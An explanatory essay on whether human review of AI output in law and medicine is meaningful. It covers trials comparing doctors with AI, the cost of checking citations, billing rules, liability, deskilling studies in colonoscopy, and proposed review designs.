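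This also makes it seem more reasonable that the Federation of State Medical Boards asks doctors for a written reason only when they reject the AI's recommendation. If a diagnostic system is right far more often than the doctor, making the doctor write down a reason before overruling it could well save lives.

Microsoft's test does not establish that doctors have reached that point in practice. The physicians worked alone, while hospitals usually bring in specialists for cases this hard. The simulation also did not measure how well anyone treated a patient or whether the patient recovered. It presumably gave the AI an accurate case file, whereas a file in a clinic might list chest pain that the patient never had.

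### Doctor plus AI against AI alone

A few trials have tested doctors working with AI. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 doctors to diagnose written cases with or without GPT-4. Both groups could use their normal reference works. A second trial by Goh and colleagues (2025) tested 92 doctors on deciding what to do next for a patient. McDuff and colleagues (2025) tested a Google model with 20 doctors, using published cases from the same journal that Microsoft used. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a commentary in *Nature Medicine*, collects the scores.

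| Trial | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, 50 doctors | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| Management, 92 doctors | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% | 91% |
| Hard published cases, 20 doctors | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% | 50% |

The last column divides the doctors' improvement with AI by the improvement they would have made by matching the AI's score. In the first trial, for example, they gained two points, but they would have gained 18 by matching the AI. The two-point gain was small enough to be due to chance.

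In all three trials, doctors scored higher with AI than without it, but lower than the AI working alone. The gap between doctors using AI and the AI alone was trivial in the management trial.

In the first trial, participants had access to a chatbot and an hour for up to six cases, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. They could decide how much to use it and what to ask, so some may never have seen the answer that GPT-4 gave when it worked alone. The trial therefore can't show that doctors rejected good advice. A doctor who reviews a finished diagnosis has a different and perhaps easier task.

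Companies have long since replaced the models in these trials, and the gap has probably grown. In the Harvard study that Michigan Public reported on, OpenAI's o1, which is also an old model now, scored 89% on management reasoning, while doctors scored 34%. o1 also gave second opinions on 76 real emergency cases from the written record, where its lead was much smaller, at 67.1% to 55.3%.

The figures reasonably support letting AI diagnose alone in some settings, particularly where patients would otherwise wait a long time for one overworked generalist. But most of the evidence comes from written cases that someone had already tidied up. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that few randomized studies have tested AI during a live conversation, while the doctor is still finding out what is wrong. The severity of errors also matters,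 not just average accuracy. The commentary reports that when 31 language models were tested on real requests from primary care doctors to specialists, they made recommendations that could cause severe harm in as many as 22.2% of cases.

Lawyers can supervise an AI that outperforms them more easily than physicians can. In the Vals AI study, four AI products answered legal research questions more accurately than practising lawyers did, but a lawyer can still check a citation by opening the case and reading it. Lawyers' own judgment matters most on questions they can't look up, such as whether to settle, and there they may have the same difficulty that physicians have with hard cases.

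None of these trials had doctors review an AI's finished diagnoses for real patients, or followed patients to see whether a reviewer had prevented any harm. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent assessments. The study as planned should show how the AI and the doctors each perform with real patients, but it can't show whether doctors would catch the AI's mistakes, because they won't be reviewing its work.

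## What does checking cost, and who carries the blame?

Checking can use up most of the time AI saves on a court filing. Lawyers who bill by the hour may charge for the checking, but lawyers on a flat fee earn more per hour if they skip it. Doctors with AI scribes save about 16 minutes in eight hours of appointments, so even a short extra check of each note could cancel the gain. If an error gets through, the professional who signed the work usually takes most of the blame, even if someone else built and chose the tool.

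### The verification-value paradox

In *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), Yuvaraj, who teaches law at the University of Auckland, argues that whatever time AI saves lawyers creates a matching need to check its output by hand, so its net value to them is often negligible. He reasons that AI models cannot distinguish true statements from false ones and that users cannot see how a model reached its output. Lawyers must stand by everything they produce, so they have to check all of it. The more they entrust to AI, the more its mistakes could harm their clients. In a commentary, *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), Yuvaraj applies the paradox to research, drafting and document review, and calls it a hypothesis.

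An invented example shows how it could work. Suppose a lawyer needs 240 minutes to research and write a brief by hand. With AI, the lawyer spends 15 minutes on prompts, 6 minutes checking each of the 20 citations, and 60 minutes reviewing the analysis:

15 + (20 × 6) + 60 = 195 minutes

The lawyer saves 45 minutes, or about 19%. Without checking, the lawyer would save 225 minutes, so checking uses up 80% of the gain. Small changes to the example can turn the saving into a loss.

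| Version of the example | Minutes with AI | Minutes saved |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 195 | 45 |
| Each citation takes 9 minutes to check | 255 | −15 |
| Two cases are fake, and each takes 25 minutes to replace | 245 | −5 |
| The lawyer also spends an hour looking for authorities the AI missed | 255 | −15 |
| The lawyer skips the citations | 75 | 165 |

The fourth row is the most troubling, because a lawyer can't find missing authorities by reading the draft. The last row shows why people skip checking, since a lawyer who doesn't check the citations saves almost four times as much time as one who does.

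Still, the example does not support Yuvaraj's claim that checking must grow in step with efficiency. Reading 20 cases takes two hours whether the draft took a minute or a week. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI raises billing questions for US lawyers* (2024) reports that an American Bar Association task force expected a brief written with AI to take substantially less time, even after the lawyer had checked every citation. People keep asking a columnist at Law Journal Newsletters (2026) when AI will take 20% off their legal bills, and on the first row's figures it takes off nearly that much.

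### Tasks that are quicker to check than to do

AI saves time if prompting, checking and correcting together take less time than doing the work by hand. Some tasks pass that test easily.

| Task | What a proper check involves | Does AI save time? |
|---|---|---|
| Shortening a letter the lawyer wrote | Reading the new version | Yes |
| Finding a case that supports a point | Reading the case | Yes |
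| Drafting a standard clause from agreed terms | Comparing it with the terms | Usually |
| Sorting 1,000 contracts for a first look | Reading a random sample | Yes |
| Summarizing one contract that a client will rely on | Reading the contract | Little or none |
| Surveying the law of all fifty states | Repeating the search in each state | Little or none |

*GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a reply on the Canadian legal site Slaw, points out that lawyers have always checked junior colleagues' memos and experts' reports. It argues that editing a draft that is 60% right is faster than starting from a blank page, and that Yuvaraj has no timing data to show otherwise. A reader who disagreed commented that a lawyer can waste a long time looking for a case that doesn't exist, which doesn't happen with citations from a textbook.

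The reply is more convincing about drafting, but the reader's comment is more convincing about research. LawSites' *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025) describes a test in which human lawyers took nearly 13 minutes per task and the AI tools took seconds. All the tools correctly reproduced a 10% penalty, while one lawyer typed 9%. A lawyer could check that figure at a glance and still save nearly all of the 13 minutes. But another task required company details from a screenshot, and only the human lawyer got them all. To catch the tools' errors there, a reviewer would have to go back to the source material, which is much of the original work.

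### Measured savings

Trials with law students suggest larger savings than the brief does. Choi and colleagues found that GPT-4 saved fast and slow students roughly the same amount of time. Schwarcz and colleagues measured productivity gains of 50% to 130% with newer tools. If the quality of the work had stayed the same, those gains would mean finishing in about 33% to 57% less time.

The students were not submitting their work to a judge, so they may have checked less than a practising lawyer would need to. In Insurance Thought Leadership's *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work*, one of the second trial's researchers concedes that correcting AI-assisted work has often been slower than doing the work directly, especially for highly skilled lawyers, but thinks the evidence is starting to favour AI.

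Faster work may not make cases cheaper. A report discussed on a Lawfare podcast lists human oversight as one of three obstacles to lower legal costs. Another is an arms race in litigation, since both sides may file more if they can write faster.

For doctors, the best evidence comes from clinics that introduced AI scribes. *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, April 2026) compared 1,809 clinicians who had received a scribe with 6,772 who had not, at five American academic health systems. The scribe group spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation per eight hours of scheduled appointments, a reduction of about 10%. Their work outside scheduled hours did not change significantly.

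Clinicians who used an AI scribe for at least half of their visits saved 27 minutes. Only 32% used one that often, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use*. At four of the five sites, clinicians chose whether to have a scribe, so frequent users may differ from the rest in other ways. Rotenstein and colleagues also describe a randomized trial of two scribes, in which one cut documentation time by 9.5% and the other made no significant difference.

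Other studies report bigger effects. In simulated primary care visits, *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* found that scribes cut documentation time by 69% but did not significantly shorten the visits. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* found that doctors saved 73 seconds per patient, or 28%. That study counted only visits in which doctors used the scribe, whereas Rotenstein and colleagues included clinicians who seldom turned theirs on. *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency* found 1.8 minutes saved per appointment and no change in after-hours documentation. However, *Beyond human ears* cites a study of 45 clinicians whose after-hours work fell by 29%.

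These savings presumably already account for any checking the clinicians did in the record, though they may not have done much. For a doctor who sees 16 patients in eight hours, saving 16 minutes means saving one minute per patient. Reading the history back to the patient is probably the best way to catch an invented symptom, and it could easily take that minute. Clinicians with scribes also saw about one more patient every two weeks, which brought in an estimated $167 a month. If a clinic fills the saved time with extra appointments, doctors can't use it for checking.

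### What lawyers may charge for

Under Formal Opinion 512, lawyers who bill by the hour may charge only for the time they actually spend. If a lawyer takes 15 minutes to prompt an AI for a draft, the client pays for those 15 minutes and for the time spent reviewing the result, but not for the hours the lawyer would once have spent writing. The American Bar Association's ethics committee added that it may be unreasonable to charge the same flat fee as before if AI makes the work much faster. Lawyers also can't normally charge a client for learning a tool that they will use for other clients.

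The State Bar of California likewise lets lawyers charge for writing prompts and for reviewing and editing output. It treats an ordinary AI subscription as overhead, like the cost of a library, so the lawyer's fee should cover it. A lawyer may pass on the cost of a tool used specifically for one client's matter if the fee agreement discloses this, but needs the client's informed written consent to add a profit.

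New York's October 2026 guidelines tell lawyers not to bill for time that AI saved or for time spent learning a new tool, according to Law360's *NY State Bar Says Attys Can't Bill Time Saved By AI*. They may bill for checking, according to the headline of Captain Compliance's *New York Bar Tells Lawyers* (2026). Virginia's 2025 opinion is more lenient on flat fees. It treats time as only one factor in whether a fee is reasonable, so a lawyer need not charge less just because the work went faster.

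How lawyers charge affects whether checking is financially worthwhile. The table shows the brief from the earlier example billed first at $300 an hour and then at a flat fee of $1,200.

| | By hand | With AI, citations checked | With AI, citations skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 240 minutes | 195 minutes | 75 minutes |
| Bill at $300 an hour | $1,200 | $975 | $375 |
| Earnings per hour from a $1,200 flat fee | $300 | $369 | $960 |

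A lawyer who bills by the hour loses $225 by using AI, but the client pays $600 for the two hours spent checking citations. A lawyer who charges a flat fee has a good reason to use AI, but an even stronger reason to skip checking them.

Cutting the flat fee to $975 passes the careful lawyer's saving on to the client, but the careless lawyer would still earn $780 an hour and the careful one $300. If careless competitors pushed the price down to $375, a lawyer who checked everything would earn about $115 an hour.

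California's guidance suggests flat fees for predictable work, set to reflect the time AI saves. Clients know the price in advance, but they can't see whether anyone checked the work. A client who agrees to a flat fee would benefit from a written promise that a lawyer will read every cited case.

The ban on charging for learning is fair to clients, who shouldn't pay to train their lawyer, but it may also discourage lawyers from testing tools. A lawyer who tests an AI on a client's own contracts can reasonably bill for that as review, but a firm that tests a product before buying it has to cover the cost itself. A large firm can spread that cost over hundreds of clients, while a lawyer working alone may skip the test.

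### The moral crumple zone

When checking fails, the blame often falls on the nearest human, even if they barely controlled the system. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organizations behind it.

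One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. After ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, the pilots stalled the aircraft, and much of the blame fell on them. But automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude.

The idea fits the nurse with the sepsis alert, who did not choose the software and cannot adjust it. It doesn't fit a lawyer who chose a chatbot, had access to a legal database and filed a brief without opening the cited cases, because that lawyer could have prevented the error at any point. Most of the lawyers whom courts have fined so far are in this second group.

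If a partner gives a junior lawyer one hour to check an AI-written brief with 40 citations, the junior has 90 seconds for each. At six minutes each, the work would take four hours. The partner set the limit, but the junior may have to explain a fake case to the judge.

### Liability for following the AI and for rejecting it

A doctor may worry about a lawsuit whether they follow an AI's advice or reject it. *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019), by the law professors Price, Gerke and Cohen, analyzes the possible cases under ordinary malpractice law, which compares the doctor's care with the professional standard.

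Suppose an AI recommends an unusually high dose of a drug. A doctor who gives it and harms the patient risks liability, because the dose departed from standard care. A doctor who gives the usual dose is fairly safe from liability, even if the AI was right. Price and colleagues concluded that the legally safest way to use AI was to confirm what the doctor already planned to do. Using it only that way would waste much of its value, because it would never improve the doctor's decisions.

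Rejecting AI advice may become riskier. As tools improve and careful doctors come to rely on them, following a good tool may become part of standard care. Oregon's medical board already expects this to happen. A doctor could then face a claim either for following wrong AI advice or for rejecting correct advice. *Calibrating AI Reliance* (Patil, Myers and Lu-Myers, 2025) argues that this demands a superhuman ability to know when to trust the AI.

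The law does not hold a doctor liable for a reasonable decision merely because it turned out badly. But in practice, a jury hears the case knowing whether the doctor or the AI was right, and a correct AI warning in the file can make the doctor's decision look careless.

Bernstein and colleagues (2025) tested this in a randomized experiment. They asked 1,334 American adults to imagine they were jurors in a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The table shows the share who sided with the patient.

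| What the AI did | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |

Participants were much more likely to blame the radiologist for missing a problem when the AI had found it. When the AI missed it too, blame fell slightly, but the drop could have been due to chance. AI therefore seems to add more legal risk when it disagrees with the doctor than it removes when it agrees. Blame fell when participants learned the AI's error rates, so doctors have a practical reason to ask vendors for those figures.

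*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) describes an earlier experiment in which 2,000 American adults judged a doctor whose choice of drug dose had harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice more favorably than those who rejected it. When it had recommended an unusual dose, doctors gained no similar advantage by rejecting it and giving the usual one. The public may be more forgiving of doctors who follow AI than Price and colleagues' reading of the law suggests.

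Participants in these experiments read short descriptions and decided alone, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate together. Most malpractice claims never reach a jury, but lawyers settle claims partly by guessing what a jury would do, so jurors' instincts can affect those cases too.

A doctor who wants to avoid blame might order another test whenever the AI raises an alarm. That may be good medicine for a possible brain bleed. But if most of a tool's alarms are false, patients will undergo many unnecessary tests to protect their doctors from lawsuits.

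### Vendors and hospitals

Patients who sue a vendor face several obstacles. They may have to identify a defect in the design, which is difficult with a model that nobody can fully explain. Some courts have doubted whether software counts as a product. The vendor may also argue that it only had to warn the doctor, who was then responsible for the patient.

Contracts can shift the risk further. *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Mello and Guha, 2024) describes how vendors use disclaimers and "hold harmless" clauses, under which the hospital agrees to cover losses the vendor might otherwise have to pay. The paper advises hospitals to negotiate these terms when they buy a tool. A large hospital system may succeed, but a rural clinic probably has to accept the standard contract or do without the product.

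Hospitals can be liable for their employees' negligence and, in some cases, for their own carelessness in choosing or maintaining equipment, so they have a financial reason to test AI tools. They also have a reason to argue that the tool worked properly and the doctor or nurse misused it, particularly if the doctor is not their employee.

Clients harmed by legal AI will usually sue their lawyer, since they have no contract with the vendor. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) argues that invented output is a foreseeable engineering risk rather than a random glitch. This argument weakens the excuse, common in the early sanctions cases, that a lawyer did not know AI could invent a case. It should also count against vendors that knew of the risk and still advertised their products as free of hallucinations, though so far courts have fined the lawyers who believed the advertising.

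### The case for holding one person responsible

There is a good argument for the present arrangement, despite its unfairness. A client or patient knows who is responsible and need not work out whether a bad prompt, a faulty model or a careless reader caused the harm. If responsibility were split among a doctor, a hospital and two software companies, each could blame the others while the patient waited for compensation. The professional is also the one who knows the particular case and can stop an error before it does harm.

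Full responsibility may also give professionals a reason to keep checking. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers still check AI-written briefs because checking is less of a burden than sanctions, malpractice suits and damage to their reputation.

The threat of punishment probably gives most lawyers enough reason to check their citations, but fines alone do not. Checking the 20 citations in the example takes a lawyer on a flat fee two hours, worth $600. That is twice the $300 expected fine estimated earlier for a fake citation, and the expected fine for not checking is even lower because many unchecked briefs contain no fake citations. The threat works only if lawyers also fear suspension or losing clients.

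Doctors still review what AI writes, so the article also describes checking in medicine as intact. But in the simulation with AI-drafted messages, doctors missed two thirds of the errors. The threat of blame can lead doctors to read a draft, but it doesn't give them the time or information they need to find its errors.

Clients and patients can hold one person responsible without that person bearing the whole loss. A hospital could compensate an injured patient and then recover part of the money from the vendor, if their contract allows it. A law firm could seek similar terms from the company that sells its research tool. The patient or client would be paid just as quickly, and the vendor would have a financial reason to reduce errors. Such contracts would not help with discipline, because only the professional has a licence that can be taken away.

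## What would make human review meaningful?

Human review is meaningful if the reviewer can detect an AI's error and change the outcome. That depends on whether the reviewer has the necessary skill, the source material, enough time, the authority to overrule the system, and feedback on their own mistakes. Lawyers who check citations usually have all of these, but a doctor who signs an AI-drafted note in the evening often lacks the source material, the time, and the feedback.

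### Oversight that exists on paper

Lawmakers often require humans to oversee AI without defining what that involves. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 policies. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, a restriction an agency can avoid by having someone click "approve". Fourteen stressed that officials keep their discretion. Only seven required human involvement to be "meaningful", and none of those defined the term precisely.

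The seven policies suggested that a reviewer should understand how the algorithm works, be able to overrule it, and weigh all the relevant information instead of depending on it. Green argues that the power to overrule does little good because people use it badly. American judges, for example, often override algorithms that recommend releasing a defendant, typically with worse results. Police in London made the opposite mistake and trusted facial recognition matches far too much. Green concludes that people can't reliably oversee algorithms, and that requiring them to do so creates a false sense of security and shifts blame onto junior staff.

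Green's conclusion seems too pessimistic for some professional work. Many of Green's examples are predictions, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, which a judge cannot check when making a decision. A lawyer, however, can check a citation by opening the case. Green also mentions that staff using a child welfare tool in Pennsylvania overrode many of its errors.

In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue that policymakers should regulate the whole system of human and machine instead of carelessly adding a person to it. A rule telling a nurse to use her judgment about sepsis alerts regulates only the nurse. To regulate the system, policymakers could set rules on how many patients she has, how often the alert may be wrong and whom she can call.

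### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

European law spells out what oversight requires in more detail than most laws do. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires companies to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias.

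Legislators voted in June 2026 to postpone Article 14, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in listed areas such as employment, education and the administration of justice, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

Those products include most AI medical devices, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. A sepsis alert would therefore probably count as high-risk, while a scribe that only writes up conversations might not. The category for the administration of justice seems aimed at systems that courts use, so a law firm's own research tool probably falls outside it.

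The article omits much of what a reviewer needs, including enough time and a way to find out later whether a decision was right. *Automation bias in the AI Act* also criticizes its focus on the companies that provide AI, because the setting in which people work contributes to their over-reliance on machines. Awareness of the bias may not help much, since doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI still followed wrong advice.

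### Five conditions

Taken together, this scholarship and the experiments on error detection suggest five conditions for meaningful review.

1. The reviewer could do the work without the AI, or at least recognize a wrong answer.
2. The reviewer has the source material, and not just the AI's account of it.
3. The reviewer has enough time to compare the two.
4. The reviewer can overrule the system without being punished for a reasonable decision.
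5. The reviewer finds out when they were wrong, both when they accepted an error and when they rejected a correct answer.

The list doesn't include an understanding of how the algorithm works, which the policies in Green's survey called for. Knowing the subject seems more useful for catching errors, as the mammogram experiment suggested.

A busy office most easily neglects the second and third conditions. eDiscovery Today's *Human in the Loop Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a reviewer who sees a tidy paragraph and an "Approve" button, but not which sources the system ignored or what it did five steps earlier. LexBlog (2026) warns that when AI produces work faster than people can evaluate it, the reviewer becomes a bottleneck and the organization tends to cut the review.

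Neither Article 14 nor the policies in Green's survey seem to include the fifth condition, but the power to overrule is of little use without it. A doctor who never learns how their overrides turned out can't know whether overruling the AI helps or harms patients.

The table applies the conditions to four duties, using the earlier examples of the contract summaries, the invented chest pain and the sepsis alert.

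| Duty | Skill | Source | Time | Power to overrule | Learning of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifying citations personally | Yes | Yes, the cited case | Usually, at about six minutes each | Yes | Often, from an opponent or judge |
| Sampling contract summaries | Yes | Yes, the contracts | Yes, for the sample | Yes | Seldom, outside the sample |
| Signing an AI-drafted note | Yes | Often only memory | Seldom | Yes | Rarely |
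| Responding to a sepsis alert | Partly: she can examine the patient but can't recalculate the score | Partly: the patient, but not what drove the score | Little | Partly: she can question the order but can't adjust the alert | Sometimes, if the patient gets worse |

Lawyers still file invented cases even though checking citations meets all five conditions. Meeting the conditions makes a good check possible but doesn't ensure that anyone does it. Penalties are more useful for citations than for medical notes because a lawyer who tries to check a citation will usually succeed.

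The doctor's problem is relatively easy to fix. The doctor mainly needs a minute to read the history back before the patient leaves, which supplies both the source and the feedback. The nurse can't supply most of what she lacks, because only the hospital can show her what drove the score, give her time to respond, or tell her at the end of the month how many of the alerts she dismissed were real.

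### Does using AI erode the skill needed to check it?

An employer can give a reviewer more time or better sources within weeks, but skill takes years to build, and relying on AI might gradually weaken it.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark suspicious spots on the screen. The AI was on some days and off others, so the researchers could compare colonoscopies done without it in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

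The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before they started using AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, when working without it, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The drop of six percentage points was unlikely to be due to chance, though the true drop could be anywhere from about 1.6 to 10.5 points. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

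With the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was more than on days without it but less than the 28.4% they found before they had it at all. The drop from 28.4% to 25.3% could be chance, but it raises the possibility that earlier trials overstated how much AI improves detection. If the doctors in those trials' comparison groups also used AI on other days, their unaided work may have been worse than usual.

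Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, who offered other explanations. The number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after the AI was introduced, from 795 to 1,382, so tired or hurried doctors might have missed more. Osmani also doubted that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that the doctors may just have changed their habits.

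The objection about workload is weaker than it sounds because the study counted only diagnostic colonoscopies. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists, so the doctors' total workload may have risen by much less than those figures suggest. But these patients may have differed in ways that the researchers couldn't adjust for.

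The study also calls for caution because it had only 19 doctors, so a change in the work of a few could account for much of the result. The rate fell by 15.1 points for the five women but by only 2.9 for the 14 men, and the smaller drop could be chance. The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy as before, so the ones they missed may mostly have been less dangerous. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never received the AI.

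When the study came out, the researchers told The Hospitalist that the drop "points to a genuine change in behavior". By December 2025, in a reply to letters from other doctors, they were describing the study as a way to generate hypotheses. One of those letters, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), proposed that the doctors in the study had reallocated their skill. With software detecting polyps, they might give more attention to exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do next. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this harmless unless an institution fails to preserve the abilities people need when the AI is missing or wrong.

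A larger trial in Norway found no lasting loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
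|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement with AI was statistically significant. Neither group did significantly better or worse after they stopped using the AI than before they started.

Both studies can be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote the Polish study, suggest that the effect may fade once doctors stop using AI. The Norwegian measure also excluded polyps under five millimetres, so it could have missed a decline in finding small ones.

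On this evidence, the Polish doctors probably got into the habit of relying on the AI rather than forgetting how to look. A habit is less alarming than a lost skill, but that doesn't help patients while the habit lasts. A reviewer is supposed to notice what the AI missed, but will normally be someone who uses AI every day.

There is still very little evidence from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* looked for direct evidence that clinicians lose skills and found only the Polish study. Research in other fields also suggests that people lose skills when they rely on automation. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, describes accountants who lost access to automated software after using it for over a decade and had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

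Beginners may never acquire the skill at all, a risk that *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* calls "never-skilling". In a trial that Lenharo reports, 52 software engineers did a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant, and then took a quiz on it. Those who had used AI scored 50% on average, and the others 67%. The AI group did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors, the skill a reviewer needs most. However, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a study of six endoscopists, concluded that training with AI improved their later colonoscopies, so how people learn with AI may matter.

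A profession that relies on human reviewers to catch an AI's mistakes can't treat the reviewers' skill as obsolete, though some other lost skills may not be worth keeping. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) quotes the surgeon Nabil Chehade, who once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he says, they don't need to. That is a fair answer when surgeons can handle the new method's complications without the old skill.

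Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular work or simulation with the AI switched off, and measuring how well people perform with and without it. Levartovsky and Kopylov, in another letter published alongside theirs, want such sessions for trainees. Alberta's nursing college already advises nurses to keep up skills such as calculating doses. These precautions are sensible, but Yuichi Mori, who worked on both colonoscopy studies, told Lenharo that there is "no established solution" yet.

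### Six ways to design a review

A reviewer can write down their own answer before seeing the AI's. This keeps them from simply drifting towards the AI's answer, and any disagreement shows them where to look. Suppose a doctor and an AI are each right 95% of the time and make their mistakes independently. Both would be right in about 90 cases out of 100, and both would be wrong in only one case in 400. They would disagree in about ten cases out of 100, and the doctor could take a second look at those. The Polish researchers' reply cites behavioural studies suggesting that such "cognitive forcing" might help, but few clinical studies have tested it. Writing an answer first doesn't always protect good work, since law students who had written strong memos sometimes let an AI make them worse. It also means doing the work twice, though a doctor with an AI scribe might just note the two or three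 main findings before opening the draft.

An employer can also plant test errors in the AI's output and record whether the reviewer catches them. Airport security systems similarly project images of fake weapons onto X-rays of real bags. A doctor who sees 16 patients a day signs about 4,000 notes a year. Planting errors in 2% of them would test the doctor 80 times, enough to estimate their catch rate to within about 11 percentage points. If the AI gets 1% of notes wrong, the doctor would also see errors three times as often as without the tests, and have more reason to stay alert. A planted error could end up in a real record, so the software has to hold each note until it has removed any planted errors. Law firms should probably limit planted citations to training exercises, because a fake citation that reached a court would be very hard to explain.

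A second reader helps less than people might expect. If two doctors each independently missed two thirds of the errors in AI-drafted messages, together they would still miss 44%. The real figure would probably be higher, because doctors are likely to miss the same errors and each may count on the other to read carefully. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a camera, Article 14 generally requires two people to verify a result "separately". A second reader who sees the first one's approval is hardly independent. Paying two professionals makes sense for a cancer scan, but not for every clinic note.

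Automatic citation checks are cheap and fast, and they suit court filings better than any other work. They are good at finding cases that don't exist, but Liu and colleagues found that they often miss subtler errors, such as wrong page references. A lawyer could run a check first and spend the time saved on reading. But a lawyer who gets a clean report may be tempted not to read at all, and the report would not by itself satisfy California's rule that a responsible attorney must personally verify each citation.

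Software can link each claim to its source, so that a reviewer can check it in seconds. If an AI scribe linked every line of a note to a moment in the recording, a doctor who clicked on the line about chest pain would hear no mention of it. Playing ten seconds for each of 20 lines would take just over three minutes, compared with 15 for the whole consultation. The doctor could also check only new symptoms and changes in medication. But people may not use the source well even when they have it, as the study of heart tracings showed, and links can't show what the AI left out.

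In a random audit, someone fully rechecks a small share of finished work. Auditors find errors too late to prevent them, but they can tell reviewers about mistakes that would otherwise go unnoticed. Audits also make it risky for reviewers to skip their review. If a firm audits one brief in 20, a lawyer who files 40 a year has an 87% chance of facing at least one audit. The auditor can ask to see the lawyer's notes on the cited cases, and so catch a careless lawyer whose citations happened to be correct.

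*How AI can Learn from the Law* (Cohen, Babic and Gerke, 2023) proposes using human experts only on appeal, after someone challenges an algorithm's decision. This would save a great deal of time, but it would work only if people can tell that something has gone wrong. For example, a patient who has never seen their record can't challenge an incorrect symptom in it.

No bar association or licensing board seems to require any of the six designs. The table shows the nearest equivalents.

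| Design | Nearest thing that a bar or board has adopted |
|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the AI's answer | Alberta's nursing college tells nurses to compare AI output with their own assessment, in no set order |
| Planted test errors | None known |
| A second reader | None known specifically for AI output |
| Automatic citation checks | None known |
| Links from claims to sources | Alberta's college advises nurses to use tools that explain their output |
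| Random audits | England's solicitors' regulator authorized Garfield, which planned to move to checking a sample |

The American Bar Association's contract example also resembles an audit, but the lawyer checks a sample before relying on the tool, and nobody has to repeat the check.

Regulators may be wise not to mandate review designs that few people have tested in ordinary work, but they could ask for evidence that a review works. Green would require government agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that research supports their proposed human oversight, and then to win public approval. A hospital could test its own review process in an afternoon by giving its doctors a few dozen AI-drafted messages, some with known errors, and counting how many errors they catch. If they miss two thirds, as the doctors in the Baltimore–Washington simulation did, the hospital should not count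 their signatures as a safeguard.
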